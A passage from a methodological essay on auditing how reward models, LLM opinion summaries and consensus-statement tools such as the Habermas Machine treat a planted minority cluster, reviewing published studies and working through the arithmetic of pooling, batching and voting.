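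Comparisons also don't record how much a reply matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model gives lower scores to replies that mention it. This spares the majority a small inconvenience but deprives poorer students of information they depend on. Mentioning the grant would give users more benefit on average. But the researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it receives.

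An auditor can assign each simulated contributor a strength of feeling and calculate what the comparisons left out. The fitting method isn't at fault for this loss, because it never received the information. The loss isn't always harmful either, since Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover some of this information from variation in the choices. It treats the strength of preference as a random quantity instead of a fixed number, because with a fixed number, common but weak preferences can outweigh rare but strong ones. This assumes that people's choices reflect how strongly they feel, but a person can pick the same reply every time without caring much about it.

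### Replies ranked wrongly for the minority

This pipeline can fail a minority in several ways. The reward model may rank replies in the wrong order for minority members, a method that models groups separately may not detect the minority as a cluster, or the chatbot trained on the reward model's scores may ignore the minority's preferences. A developer cannot tell from one overall score which of these problems to fix.

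Chakraborty and colleagues derive a lower bound on how far a pooled reward model must be from the model that would suit group *u*:

distance between the models' parameters ≥ ε(1 − η_u) ÷ 4*D*

Here ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, and *D* limits the size of the numbers that represent each reply. With two groups, the pooled probability's error for either group is the difference between the groups' probabilities multiplied by the other group's share. In the running example, the groups differ by 0.8 on a divisive item, so the error is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for the cluster (0.78 instead of 0.10) and 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 for the majority (0.78 instead of 0.90).

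Chakraborty and colleagues extend the bound to the trained chatbot in a further theorem, which they call an impossibility result. The theorem rules out a perfect match with every group, but the minority's preferred reply can still win. On the item about religious observances, for example, the pooled model is off by 0.34 for the cluster but still ranks the two replies in the order the cluster wants. The bound also changes little among small groups, since reducing a cluster from 15% to 1% raises 1 − η_u only from 0.85 to 0.99.

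The same researchers then varied the size of a planted group. They used GPT-4 to simulate users with two sets of preferences and trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two.

| Ratio of majority to minority users | Minority's share | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 33% | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 14% | 72.4% | 45.2% |
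| 10:1 | 9% | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the minority's loss in accuracy occurs between an even split and a ratio of two to one. The pooling formula predicts this for opposed groups, because the preferred reply changes when the minority falls below half. Beyond two to one, shrinking the minority reduces its accuracy only slowly. The figures also understate the loss on pairs that divide the groups, because the test must have included pairs on which they agreed. If the groups had disagreed about every pair, the two accuracies in each row would add up to 100%, but in the last row they add up to 113.6%.

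A developer could easily overlook this failure. Chakraborty and colleagues report that overall accuracy falls from 68.6% at an even split to 56.8% at 10:1, but their figure gives both groups equal weight. If a developer tested the 10:1 model on users in the same proportion, overall accuracy would be 68.9%, slightly higher than at an even split. Imai and colleagues found a similar effect among real contributors grouped by education. In two datasets, smaller education groups tended to get worse results than the average over all comparisons.

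The same thing can happen when a developer replaces human contributors with a language model and validates it against a pool of people. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated a larger and a smaller group of annotators, each group with its own correct answers. A model that followed the larger group passed the validation test at high rates even when it was somewhat noisier than the humans. When the larger group dominated the pool, a model that faithfully followed the smaller group rarely passed.

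The auditor has to report results on the four items about an abusive parent separately from results on the eight divisive items. A pooled model that has learned to mark down every mention of duty will get the four abuse items right without having learned the cluster's exception. A model trained only on the cluster's comparisons could instead reward duty everywhere, which would make it right on all eight divisive items and wrong on the four about abuse.

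### Clusters that nobody has labelled

Many proposed remedies fit a separate reward model to each group, which requires knowing who belongs to which. Chakraborty and colleagues infer membership with expectation-maximization, the same back-and-forth procedure that Dawid and Skene used to estimate annotators' error rates:

1. Start with one reward model per cluster.
2. Assign each user to the cluster whose model gives their recorded choices the highest probability.
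3. Retrain each model on the users now assigned to it, and repeat.

By the fourth round, the procedure had placed every user in the correct cluster. But the training data contained 60 users, split evenly between two groups, and the researchers had set the procedure to find two clusters. The result doesn't show whether it could find a minority of 30 in a population of 200, where both starting models may settle on variations within the majority. The test also needs the null population, because a procedure set to return two clusters will do so even when the auditor hasn't planted a minority.

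Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested a method that had to choose the number of rater clusters itself. They simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons of replies to 20 prompts. The raters belonged to three groups, which preferred concise, detailed and technical replies, and each rater followed their group's preference 80 to 85% of the time. The method grouped raters by the wording and length of the replies they preferred, chose three clusters and trained a reward model for each. The clusters matched the planted groups only moderately, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.443, but the cluster models still reached 67.9% accuracy on held-out raters, compared with 46.9% for a single pooled model.

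The study's design cannot support the researchers' conclusion that pooling lets majority preferences dominate, because each planted group had exactly 20 raters. The results table labels one group "majority" and two "minority" without explaining why, and the labels don't match the planted group sizes.

The pooled model is also a poor baseline. Its 46.9% accuracy is below the 50% expected from guessing between two replies, though the test set held about 240 comparisons, so a shortfall of that size could easily be luck. The model most likely learned almost nothing, perhaps because three equal groups with conflicting tastes leave little common preference to learn. A model that had learned a majority's preferences and neglected the minority's should have done well for the majority, but this one reached only 56.2% for its best-served group. The experiment shows that imperfect clusters can still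 improve predictions, which is a good reason to score group membership and reward accuracy separately. It would test minority loss much better with groups of 40, 14 and 6.

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a way to detect hidden disagreement without assigning anyone to a group. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each reply, and a wide range suggests that people judge the reply by different criteria. They tested it on a mix of comparisons, some made for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without labeling which was which. In one version, the replies themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on only the helpfulness data, 77% with only the harmlessness data, and 53% with both.

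That known-answer test succeeded, but it used an even split between the two criteria. If two groups hold opposite views, a 15% cluster produces only about half as much variance as an even split (0.15 × 0.85 against 0.5 × 0.5). A developer can use the method to find replies that need a closer look, but not to identify the people who object to them.

*PrefMoE* (2026) uses a reward model that sends different comparisons to different internal "experts", without defining explicit groups. Its scores stayed high as the pool grew from 10 to 100 annotators with differing criteria, while the scores of a competing method with a single shared encoder dropped sharply. The test varied the number of annotators, not the share of a dissenting group, so an auditor would still have to test PrefMoE with a planted minority.

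### From scores to a trained chatbot

Even a small lead in score can determine nearly everything the chatbot does. Developers usually train the chatbot to raise its score while penalizing it for moving away from the model they started with. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best possible result under this objective has a simple form:

odds of reply A over reply B after training = odds before training × e^((*r*_A − *r*_B) ÷ β)

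Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either reply. With β = 1, a gap of 1.27 produces the choice reply 78% of the time and the duty reply 22% of the time, matching the proportions in the contributors' choices. With β = 0.05, which some of the experiments below used, the odds in favour of the choice reply are about 100 billion to one. At the same β, the cluster's lead of 0.24 on the item about religious observances becomes odds of about 120 to one in its favour. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, but the size of the penalty can clearly do more to suppress a minority's preferred replies than the reward model does.

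*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a case where 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats, and argues that a model trained on the average will optimize for directness. With β = 0.05, the formula turns that 60:40 split into odds of more than 3,000 to one. The paper adds that a user in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a chatbot that is wrong for them on all three.

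An early experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues shows why the auditor has to inspect the scores as well as the chatbot. They used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. They planted a majority of 80% that preferred positive reviews and a minority of 20% that preferred short ones. After training on a single pooled reward model, GPT-2 wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

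The paper's plots show that the majority hardly cared about length, so majority opposition doesn't seem to explain this result. Between two equally positive reviews, the shorter one should have won about 60% of the pooled comparisons (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1). A reward model that learned this preference would have scored short, positive reviews highest, and the paper's alternative method did produce such reviews. Either the reward model missed the weaker preference for short reviews, or training raised the score in an easier way. The results don't show which, because they describe the reviews and not the reward model's accuracy for each group.

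In a later experiment, the same researchers used Tulu2-7B, a larger model, and measured both stages. GPT-4 judged whether the trained chatbot's answers were better than the untrained one's. At ratios of 6:1 and 10:1, the minority's win rate was between 45 and 49.4% in all three datasets, which suggests that training made the chatbot slightly worse for them. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts, so a single result of 45% could be chance, but all six were below 50%. GPT-4 also played the users, which may have made their preferences easier for the judge to recognize.

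### Protecting a small cluster

The alternative method, MaxMin-RLHF, applies the worst-off-group standard described earlier. It trains one reward model per group, then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the chatbot in that group's favour. In the Tulu2-7B tests, both groups' win rates were between 54.5% and 60%. The published tables give only one MaxMin result per dataset and don't vary the size of the minority.

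Bradley-Terry comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every score in one group's model leaves its predictions unchanged but can change which group looks worst off. An auditor should therefore find out how the developer puts the groups' scores on a common scale.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested MaxMin with minorities as small as 1%. A separate model for a small group has little data, and its error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. In the running example, a model trained only on the 30 planted contributors would have about 2.6 times the error of one trained on all 200 (√(200 ÷ 30)). SharedRep instead learns a set of common traits from everyone and estimates only how much weight each group gives them.

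The researchers planted a majority and a minority group in each of two tasks. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were mainly positive but also short. In the school maths task, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted step-by-step questioning. The table shows how well the trained models' outputs satisfied the minority.

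| Minority's share | Film reviews: MaxMin | Film reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True preferences known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

SharedRep did better for very small minorities in both tasks, but MaxMin overtook it in the maths task when the minority reached 15%, the size of the cluster in the running example. The maths results don't form a sensible recovery curve, because MaxMin served a 1% minority better than a 5% one, and SharedRep's score for the minority fell as the minority grew. The reported margins of error are only 0.002 to 0.004, so they probably leave out differences between training runs, which an auditor would measure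 by repeating the whole procedure.

The results may not apply to other minorities, because Mukherjee and colleagues gave both methods every contributor's group membership and built a shared trait into each pair of groups. They also compared the methods with each other and with a model that knew the true preferences, but not with an ordinary pooled reward model, so readers cannot tell from the table how much pooling itself harms the minority.

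Other methods start from the pooled model and correct it. *PAFO* continues training it on the minority's comparisons. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* gives less weight to minority comparisons that strongly contradict a global reward model, because large disagreements are considered more likely to be errors. For a cluster like the one in the running example, this would repeat the mistake of reliability-weighted voting. The pooled model gives the cluster's choice on a divisive item a probability of 0.22. If the cluster were only 1% of the population, that would fall to 0.11, and the method would give its members' comparisons even less weight.

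In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) train the chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Their method gives each group a weight and raises it when the chatbot predicts that group's choices badly. It also adds the group's identity to the prompt, so the chatbot can answer different groups differently.

Their simulations separate the effect of group size from that of content. When the groups differed in size but their replies were equally easy to tell apart, the method did only a little better than giving each comparison from the smaller group more weight. When the groups were equal in size but one was harder to learn, the method helped where reweighting by size could not. Its advantage was largest when the groups differed in both respects. In a further test on survey answers from five countries, the two worst-served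 groups were the second and fifth. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had supplied the most data.

A method that gives more weight to whichever group it predicts worst may also favour careless contributors. Even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.69 on contributors who answer at random, compared with 0.33 on those who are 90% consistent, so the method would keep giving the random group more weight. Before trusting such a method with the 30 planted contributors, an auditor can replace them with 30 who answer at random, label those as a group, and check whether training favours them as much as it favours the planted group.

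## Testing LLM summaries of opinions

For a reward model, the pooling formula predicts roughly how a 15% cluster will change the scores. Summaries have no such formula, but pipelines that condense many comments usually work in stages, so an auditor can check what each stage does to the planted view.

In the running example, each of the 200 contributors writes a paragraph about the user who is considering a job abroad. The planted stance appears in 44 of the texts, and the planted reason and exception appear in 27.

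### Selecting and clustering comments

The planted reason can be lost before the model reads anything, because developers may send only a sample of the comments to save money. Two hundred comments fit easily into a current model's input, but larger collections are expensive to process. In *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, the reviews of a single New York hotel came to over 54,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. A random sample of 20 of the 200 comments misses the planted reason about 5% of the time, and a sample of five misses it 48% of the time.

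Other pipelines cluster the comments and summarize each cluster. They usually turn every comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, then apply the *k*-means algorithm. It assigns each embedding to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats. Each round lowers the sum of squared distances between the embeddings and their centres.

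A small group has little effect on that sum. Suppose k-means looks for two clusters. Separating the 44 comments with the planted stance from the other 156 lowers the sum by (44 × 156 ÷ 200)*D*², or about 34*D*², where *D* is the distance between the centres of the two groups. But the comments also differ in subject, with some about money and others about the mother's health. If this variation follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, dividing all 200 comments by subject lowers the sum by 200 × (2 ÷ π)*s*², or about 127*s*². Dividing by subject therefore lowers the sum more unless *D* is more than about 1.9*s*. If only 22 comments had the planted stance, *D* would have to exceed 2.55*s*.

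Clustering probably often groups texts mainly by subject. Diaz-Rodriguez (2025), in *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering*, tested k-means with the same embeddings on several datasets and gave it the correct number of clusters each time. It grouped 77% of texts correctly when the groups were the purposes of requests to virtual assistants, but only 21% when the groups were emotions. Diaz-Rodriguez also tried summarizing each cluster from a sample of ten documents. With repeated summaries, this sorted texts slightly better than summarizing every document in the cluster. That result concerns only the sorting, though. In a large cluster where 13.5% of comments give the planted reason, a random sample of ten would miss that reason about 23% of the time.

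Clustering people by their votes avoids some of these problems. On Polis, an online platform, participants submit short statements and rate one another's, and the software uses the ratings to map their opinions and find statements with broad support. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) reports that Polis is a key tool of vTaiwan, a public consultation process that has involved over 200,000 people and contributed to 26 pieces of legislation. Ratings of the eight divisive items would separate the planted cluster from the majority almost perfectly, regardless of how its members write.

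The clustering method still matters. Yang and Bachmann warn that k-means often creates uneven groups or excludes outliers. For discussion groups, they instead cut a two-dimensional map of opinions like a pizza, into slices that hold equal numbers of people. This prevents tiny groups, but with 200 people in five slices of 40, even a slice that captured the whole planted cluster of 30 would contain ten other people. A summary of that slice would have to show that the planted cluster and the other ten disagree.

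### Thirty contributors in ten batches

Suppose the developer splits the 200 comments at random into ten batches of 20, has a model summarize each batch, and then merges the ten summaries. Each batch contains on average three of the 30 planted contributors, and after slips, about 2.7 comments per batch give the planted reason. A model summarizing one batch could reasonably treat this as a side issue. If it does so for all ten batches, the merging step receives no indication that 27 people gave the same reason.

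The table assumes that a summary includes a point only if a minimum number of the batch's 20 comments make it. Real models don't follow such a simple rule, but the calculation shows how much a small change in the minimum can matter.

| Minimum number of comments | Batches that include the stance, on average | Batches that include the reason, on average | Chance that no batch includes the reason |
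|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.6 of 10 | 5.3 of 10 | 0% |
| 4 | 6.8 of 10 | 2.7 of 10 | Under 1% |
| 5 | 4.6 of 10 | 1.1 of 10 | About 20% |
| 6 | 2.6 of 10 | 0.3 of 10 | About 68% |

The merging step can then distort the remaining points, because it works from summaries and may have no record of how many people made each point. With a minimum of four, about seven batch summaries mention the stance. The merged text could easily exaggerate the minority's size by reporting that most groups of participants wanted the assistant to raise family duty, although only 22% of the comments took that position. The same text might also leave out the minority's reason as marginal, because fewer than three batch summaries mention it.

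Giving the model all 200 comments at once can help or hurt, depending on how the model selects arguments. If it includes any argument that appears at least five times in its input, a single pass always includes the reason, while batches of 20 omit it in about a fifth of cases. If it instead includes only arguments made by at least a quarter of the comments, a single pass always omits the reason, because only 13.5% of the comments give it. Batches would sometimes include it, since some contain five or more such comments by chance. An auditor can run both the single pass and the batches to see which rule better matches the model's behaviour.

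### How the final wording changes a view

Even a summary that keeps the minority's view can misstate how common it is. *Response-Aware Coarse-Graining in Summary-Mediated Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical model of how summaries affect debates, describes two such errors. Let *q* be the majority's true share. A summary that makes the sides look more even reports

½ + *c*(*q* − ½)

where *c* is less than 1. A summary that exaggerates the majority instead raises its odds, *q* ÷ (1 − *q*), to a power *a* greater than 1. In the running example, *q* is 78%. With *c* = 0.5, the summary puts the minority at 36% instead of 22%, and with *a* = 2 it puts the minority at 7%. If the groups were equal in size, neither formula would produce an error, so an audit that uses only an even split cannot detect either.

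A summary can also resemble its sources overall while leaving out a whole side. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Bias in Opinion Summarisation Through the Perspective of Opinion Diversity*, had several models summarize sets of about 20 tweets on topics such as face masks. They measured how similar each summary's embedding was to that of the tweets, and used a classifier to check which stances (for, against or neutral) appeared in both. If the tweets were for and against masks but the summary included only those in favour, it would score 1 for precision and 0.5 for coverage, giving a combined score of 0.67. Summaries with higher overall similarity did not reliably cover more stances. The models are now old, but the result is another reason not to measure recovery by similarity.

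### Running the test

*Summary of a Haystack* (2024) shows how to build a planted test for summaries. Its developers had a language model write collections of 100 documents of about 750 words each, and told it which "insights" to include in each document. They made sure every insight appeared in at least five documents and checked their record of where each one was. The insights were pieces of information, not expressions of a group's values, but an auditor can keep the same kind of record for 200 comments.

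The auditor runs the pipeline with its usual prompt, then changes one feature of the input at a time and generates new populations for each setting. Varying the cluster share gives the recovery curve. Three other features need separate runs.

The position of the planted comments matters because models don't use all parts of a long input equally. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) found that five language models systematically left out speeches from the middle when summarizing European Parliament debates. The auditor should therefore scatter the planted comments in some runs and place them together at the beginning, middle or end in others. Position also determines which batch a comment enters. If 30 members of a campaign group comment on the same day and the pipeline processes comments in order of arrival, their comments fill one batch and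 half of the next. The summaries of those two batches will probably state the group's view clearly, but the merging step may drop it because it appears in only two of the ten inputs.

To test whether wording affects the summary, the auditor compares 27 comments that give the reason in nearly the same words with 27 that each express it differently, such as "you can't resign from being a son" and "I never agreed to look after her, but that isn't the point". If the reason appears in the summary only when the comments use similar wording, the summarizer probably depends on repeated phrases.

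The auditor can cut the planted comments to one sentence each while leaving the majority's as paragraphs, and can also change the summary's word limit. A 100-word limit might leave room for the stance but not for the exception about abuse.

A reader who hasn't seen the answer key scores the stance, reason, exception and stated size separately, because proposition coverage alone doesn't show which of these is missing. The models that Najera and colleagues compared agreed on stance but not on themes, and the theme lists from two different models had an average overlap of only 0.03 (1 would mean identical lists). Deep disagreements about themes disappeared when the researchers gave the models 17 fixed categories written by experts, but the researchers concluded that the categories had suppressed the disagreements without resolving them. In the running example, a list that included "family" but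 had no category for an unchosen duty would erase the planted reason from all 27 comments.

The auditor should save the output of every stage, because the final text can show that a proposition is missing but not which stage dropped it. The table gives invented results from 100 runs of a pipeline that summarizes batches, merges the summaries and shortens the result.

| Output examined | Runs containing the stance | Runs containing the reason | Runs containing the exception |
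|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 comments | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| At least one batch summary | 100 | 88 | 41 |
| Merged summary | 97 | 52 | 12 |
| Final text | 95 | 49 | 3 |

This pipeline loses the exception mainly while summarizing batches (59 runs) and the reason mainly while merging (36 runs). A better merging prompt could help keep the reason but could not restore an exception that never reached the merging step. To test merging alone, the auditor can write ten correct batch summaries by hand and give them to the model to merge. If the reason still disappears, the merging step is losing it. The merged text can also contain a proposition that is missing from every batch summary. The model must have added it, and runs on the null population show how often this happens.

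### DeliberationBank's minorities

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* provides the most detailed published evidence on how LLM summaries treat minorities, but its minorities were real participants, not planted ones. The researchers asked ten questions on topics such as tipping, tariffs and health insurance, and collected opinions on each from 300 people in the United States. Five language models turned subsets of these 3,000 opinions into 750 summaries.

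Another 4,500 people then judged the summaries, with six people judging each one. Every judge wrote their own opinion on the question, rated how well the summary reflected that opinion, and compared the summary with another one. They also rated the first summary on how informative and neutral it was and on whether policymakers should use it. The researchers used 80% of these judgments to train DeliberationJudge, a small language model that predicts the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

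DeliberationJudge then scored summaries by 18 models, with overall averages ranging from 0.550 to 0.622. Scores rose as the number of opinions being summarized increased from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

For the minority study, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about AI. They defined the minority in two ways.

| Group | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
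|---|---|---|
| People who said their opinion differed from most people's | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Opinions that were statistical outliers in meaning | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Groups of the same size chosen at random | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

The gap is how much lower the summaries scored for representing that group than for representing everyone else. One point on the judges' five-point rating scale equals 0.125 on DeliberationJudge's scale, so a gap of 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point. A gap that size is also slightly larger than the difference between the best and worst models' overall scores. The outlier gap also appeared on all ten original questions and averaged 0.036, compared with 0.001 for random groups. Random grouping can't explain these gaps, so the summaries, the judge or both treated minority opinions differently.

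The Jaccard overlap between the two minorities, which is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either, was 0.090 for tariffs and 0.096 for AI. Many of the self-declared minority expressed uncertainty, and some held quite common views. One wrote that they weren't sure about tariffs and more data was needed. One outlier used AI for help with brewing kombucha and did not consider their opinion unusual.

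Neither definition would reliably find the planted cluster in the running example. The researchers counted an opinion as an outlier if other opinions surrounded it much less densely than they surrounded its 20 nearest neighbours. But the 27 planted comments that give the same reason are one another's neighbours, so they could form a dense group and count as ordinary. For tariffs, the researchers also searched for outliers separately among supporters, opponents and neutral participants. That method finds people with unusual reasons for a stance, but it can miss a minority whose members hold a different stance for a shared reason.

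The self-declared group's hesitant style may explain part of the gap. With a planted minority, the auditor can check this by swapping the two groups' styles.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* lists order bias among its findings, but its own analysis reports no meaningful sensitivity to order. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini and a Qwen model with 500 and 1,000 comments on each of the two questions, and scores did not consistently rise or fall with a comment's position. Cunningham and colleagues' results from the European Parliament seem to contradict this, but both could be right. If a model overlooks a named politician's speech, the omission is easy to notice in the summary. A comment about tariffs may score well even if the model never used it, because another comment made the same point. Placing all the planted comments in one part of the input ensures that they have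 no duplicates elsewhere, which makes it a stricter test of order.

### The limits of an automated judge

The gaps in DeliberationBank depend on DeliberationJudge, whose scores correlated at only about 0.48 with human judgments, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The next best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20. Giving GPT-5 five worked examples raised its correlation on representativeness to 0.37, still below DeliberationJudge's 0.47. Only one person judged each item, so some of the disagreement must come from inconsistency among people that no automated judge could predict.

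Averaging scores over 1,000 opinions reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If DeliberationJudge tends to give low scores to hesitant or unusual opinions, its scores will show a minority gap even for a summary that represents everyone well. The random groups can't reveal this bias because they contain the same mix of styles as everyone else.

An auditor can check the judge with a known-answer test. For the running example, a person writes one summary that states both groups' positions correctly and another that omits the minority's. A useful judge should rate the first summary about equally for both groups, and the second much lower for the minority. If it also rates the first summary lower for the minority, part of any gap it finds between the groups comes from the judge.

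This check is essential on a new subject. When the researchers tested DeliberationJudge on two questions that weren't in its training data, about phones in schools and flexible work, its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 for informativeness. Advice about ageing parents would also be new to it. In a planted audit, auditors can largely avoid the problem by asking a narrower question, such as whether the summary says that family duty isn't optional, and having people check a sample of the answers.

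### Keeping the minority in the summary

Asking a model to be fair may not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues added an instruction to "give equal attention to all speakers", and it did not reduce any of the biases they measured. It did help to have the model first summarize each speech separately under fixed headings, including the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and then combine the summaries. This significantly reduced the effect of speaking order in all five models, but differences between political parties and between languages remained.

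In the running example, this method would avoid the loss within batches because every comment gets its own record. The 27 records could all contain the planted reason under "argument". But none of the headings is for exceptions, so the condition about abuse might disappear at the first step. The auditor would see this by inspecting the saved records.

*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* goes further and determines the collective view before a language model writes the summary. In a test on film reviews, a model extracted each critic's opinion of aspects such as the plot and the performances. A separate procedure then looked for the set of opinions that disagreed least with the critics overall, and averaged any sets that tied. The language model only had to put the result into words.

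The benefit depended on the model. The researchers compared their method with giving a model all the reviews and asking it to combine them into a summary. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10.

| Model | Coverage of opinions: fusing reviews | Coverage of opinions: merging beliefs first | Showing contrast: fusing reviews | Showing contrast: merging beliefs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |
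| LLaMA-8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

The method improved the two weakest models but made GPT-5 worse at showing where critics disagreed, so a developer who already uses a strong model has little reason to expect the method to help. An automated judge gave the scores, and the test used naturally occurring disagreements, so the results don't show what would happen to a planted 15% minority.

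That depends on how the procedure combines the disagreements. In the running example, "raise family duty" conflicts with 156 comments and "don't raise it" conflicts with 44. If the procedure adds up conflicts, it selects "don't raise it". This is a majority vote, and it drops the minority view before the model starts writing. If the procedure uses only the worst conflict with any one contributor, the two positions tie, and averaging them would suggest an even split. Passing the counts to the writing step would preserve more information than either rule. The paper describes an earlier method in which a model counts opinions before writing. That method improved the coverage of minority opinions in larger models but worked less consistently in smaller ones.

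Developers who can't process every comment can choose a sample that resembles the full collection. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* labels each comment by sentiment, emotion and topic, then selects a stratified sample with about the same mix of labels as the full collection. The researchers tested three versions of this method on product reviews, hotel reviews and political posts. With 20 comments, the stratified samples scored 0.65 to 0.68 for covering the full collection's topics, compared with 0.57 for random samples. Summaries of the stratified samples scored 0.85 to 0.87 for similarity to a summary of all the comments, compared with 0.77 for random samples. Summarizing the stratified samples took about 97.5% fewer tokens than summarizing all the comments.

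These results don't measure minority recovery, and the researchers leave minority viewpoints to future work. The similarity score compares each summary with another summary by the same model. If the model omits the planted reason even when given all the comments, a summary of 20 comments that also omits it can still score highly.

Stratified sampling could even exclude a very small minority. Two of the three versions set a quota for each label by multiplying its share of the comments by the sample size and rounding to a whole number. With 20 places, a topic that makes up 2% of the comments gets a quota of 0.4, which rounds to zero, so the procedure never selects a comment with that label. A random sample would include at least one about a third of the time. The planted stance is common enough to get four places if the labels distinguish it from the majority's position, but labels for sentiment,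 emotion and topic may not, since people on both sides can write warmly about the same mother.

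## Testing consensus-statement generation

A consensus statement has to win people's agreement, whereas a summary can simply report that they disagree, so a model that writes consensus statements for approval may leave out whatever divides people. In the running example, including the view that family duty is not optional would probably lose votes. An auditor therefore has to test whether the pipeline ever writes a statement containing the cluster's view, and whether such a statement can win.

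### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, typically in groups of five. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the members privately wrote opinions of 10 to 200 words. A generator trained on statements that earlier groups rated highly then produced 16 candidate statements. A smaller reward model scored the candidates separately for each member to predict that member's ranking, and a Schulze vote combined the predicted rankings to select a winner. The machine repeated this process until it had several winners, which the members then ranked themselves to choose an initial statement.

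Next, each member privately wrote a critique of the initial statement. The machine generated new candidates from the opinions, the critiques and that statement, and the members ranked the new winners. Finally, they chose between the initial statement and the revised one.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants who had some training and were offered a bonus for winning. In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68% of the time. Because people might prefer whatever comes later, the researchers also compared revisions that used the critiques with revisions that ignored them, and members ranked the first kind higher.

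These results measure endorsement, which is different from recovery. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because they consider the process fair, even if it doesn't fully match their view. Some people also changed their minds. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the initial minority in 20 to 26%, so a dissenter who endorses the final text may have come to agree with the majority. When 155 outside raters compared the two kinds of statement, they rated the machine's as better at capturing the majority's perspective, but their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's.

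### One dissenter in a group of five

Suppose the developer in the running example divides the 200 contributors at random into 40 groups of five.

| Planted members in the group | Share of groups | Expected number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 17.7 |
| One | 39% | 15.7 |
| Two | 14% | 5.5 |
| Three or more | 3% | 1.1 |

About 16 of the 30 planted contributors (0.85⁴ = 52%) are the only planted member of their group. If every statement reflected its group's majority view, only about one statement in 40 would support raising family duty. A developer who counted statements would then estimate the cluster's support at under 3%.

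Slips keep some arguments out of even more groups. Only 13.5% of the texts contain the planted reason, so nobody gives it in 48% of five-person groups (0.865⁵). The model can't recover the reason in these groups, so the auditor should score their statements separately from statements that omit a reason the model has read.

Now take a group with one planted member and the question about the job abroad. Suppose the members have three candidates to rank:

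- The majority statement: the assistant helps the user think about the job and doesn't bring up family duty.
- The bridging statement: the assistant leaves the choice to the user but mentions once what they may owe their mother.
- The minority statement: the assistant tells the user that they have a duty to their mother and cannot opt out of it.

For each pair of candidates, the Schulze method counts how many members prefer each one. A candidate that beats all the others head to head wins. If no candidate does, the method compares chains of victories, such as A beating B and B beating C, and measures each chain's strength by its narrowest victory.

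In both versions of the vote below, the planted member ranks the minority statement first, the bridging statement second and the majority statement last. In the first version, the other four members rank the statements in the opposite order. In the second, two of those four move the bridging statement to the top.

| Pair | Four members united | Two of the four prefer the bridging statement |
|---|---|---|
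| Majority against bridging | 4–1 | 2–3 |
| Majority against minority | 4–1 | 4–1 |
| Bridging against minority | 4–1 | 4–1 |
| Winner | Majority statement | Bridging statement |

The planted member's ranking decides the result if the other four are divided, but otherwise makes no difference. If the planted member of a divided group were replaced by someone who prefers the majority statement, as in a null population, that statement would win 3–2.

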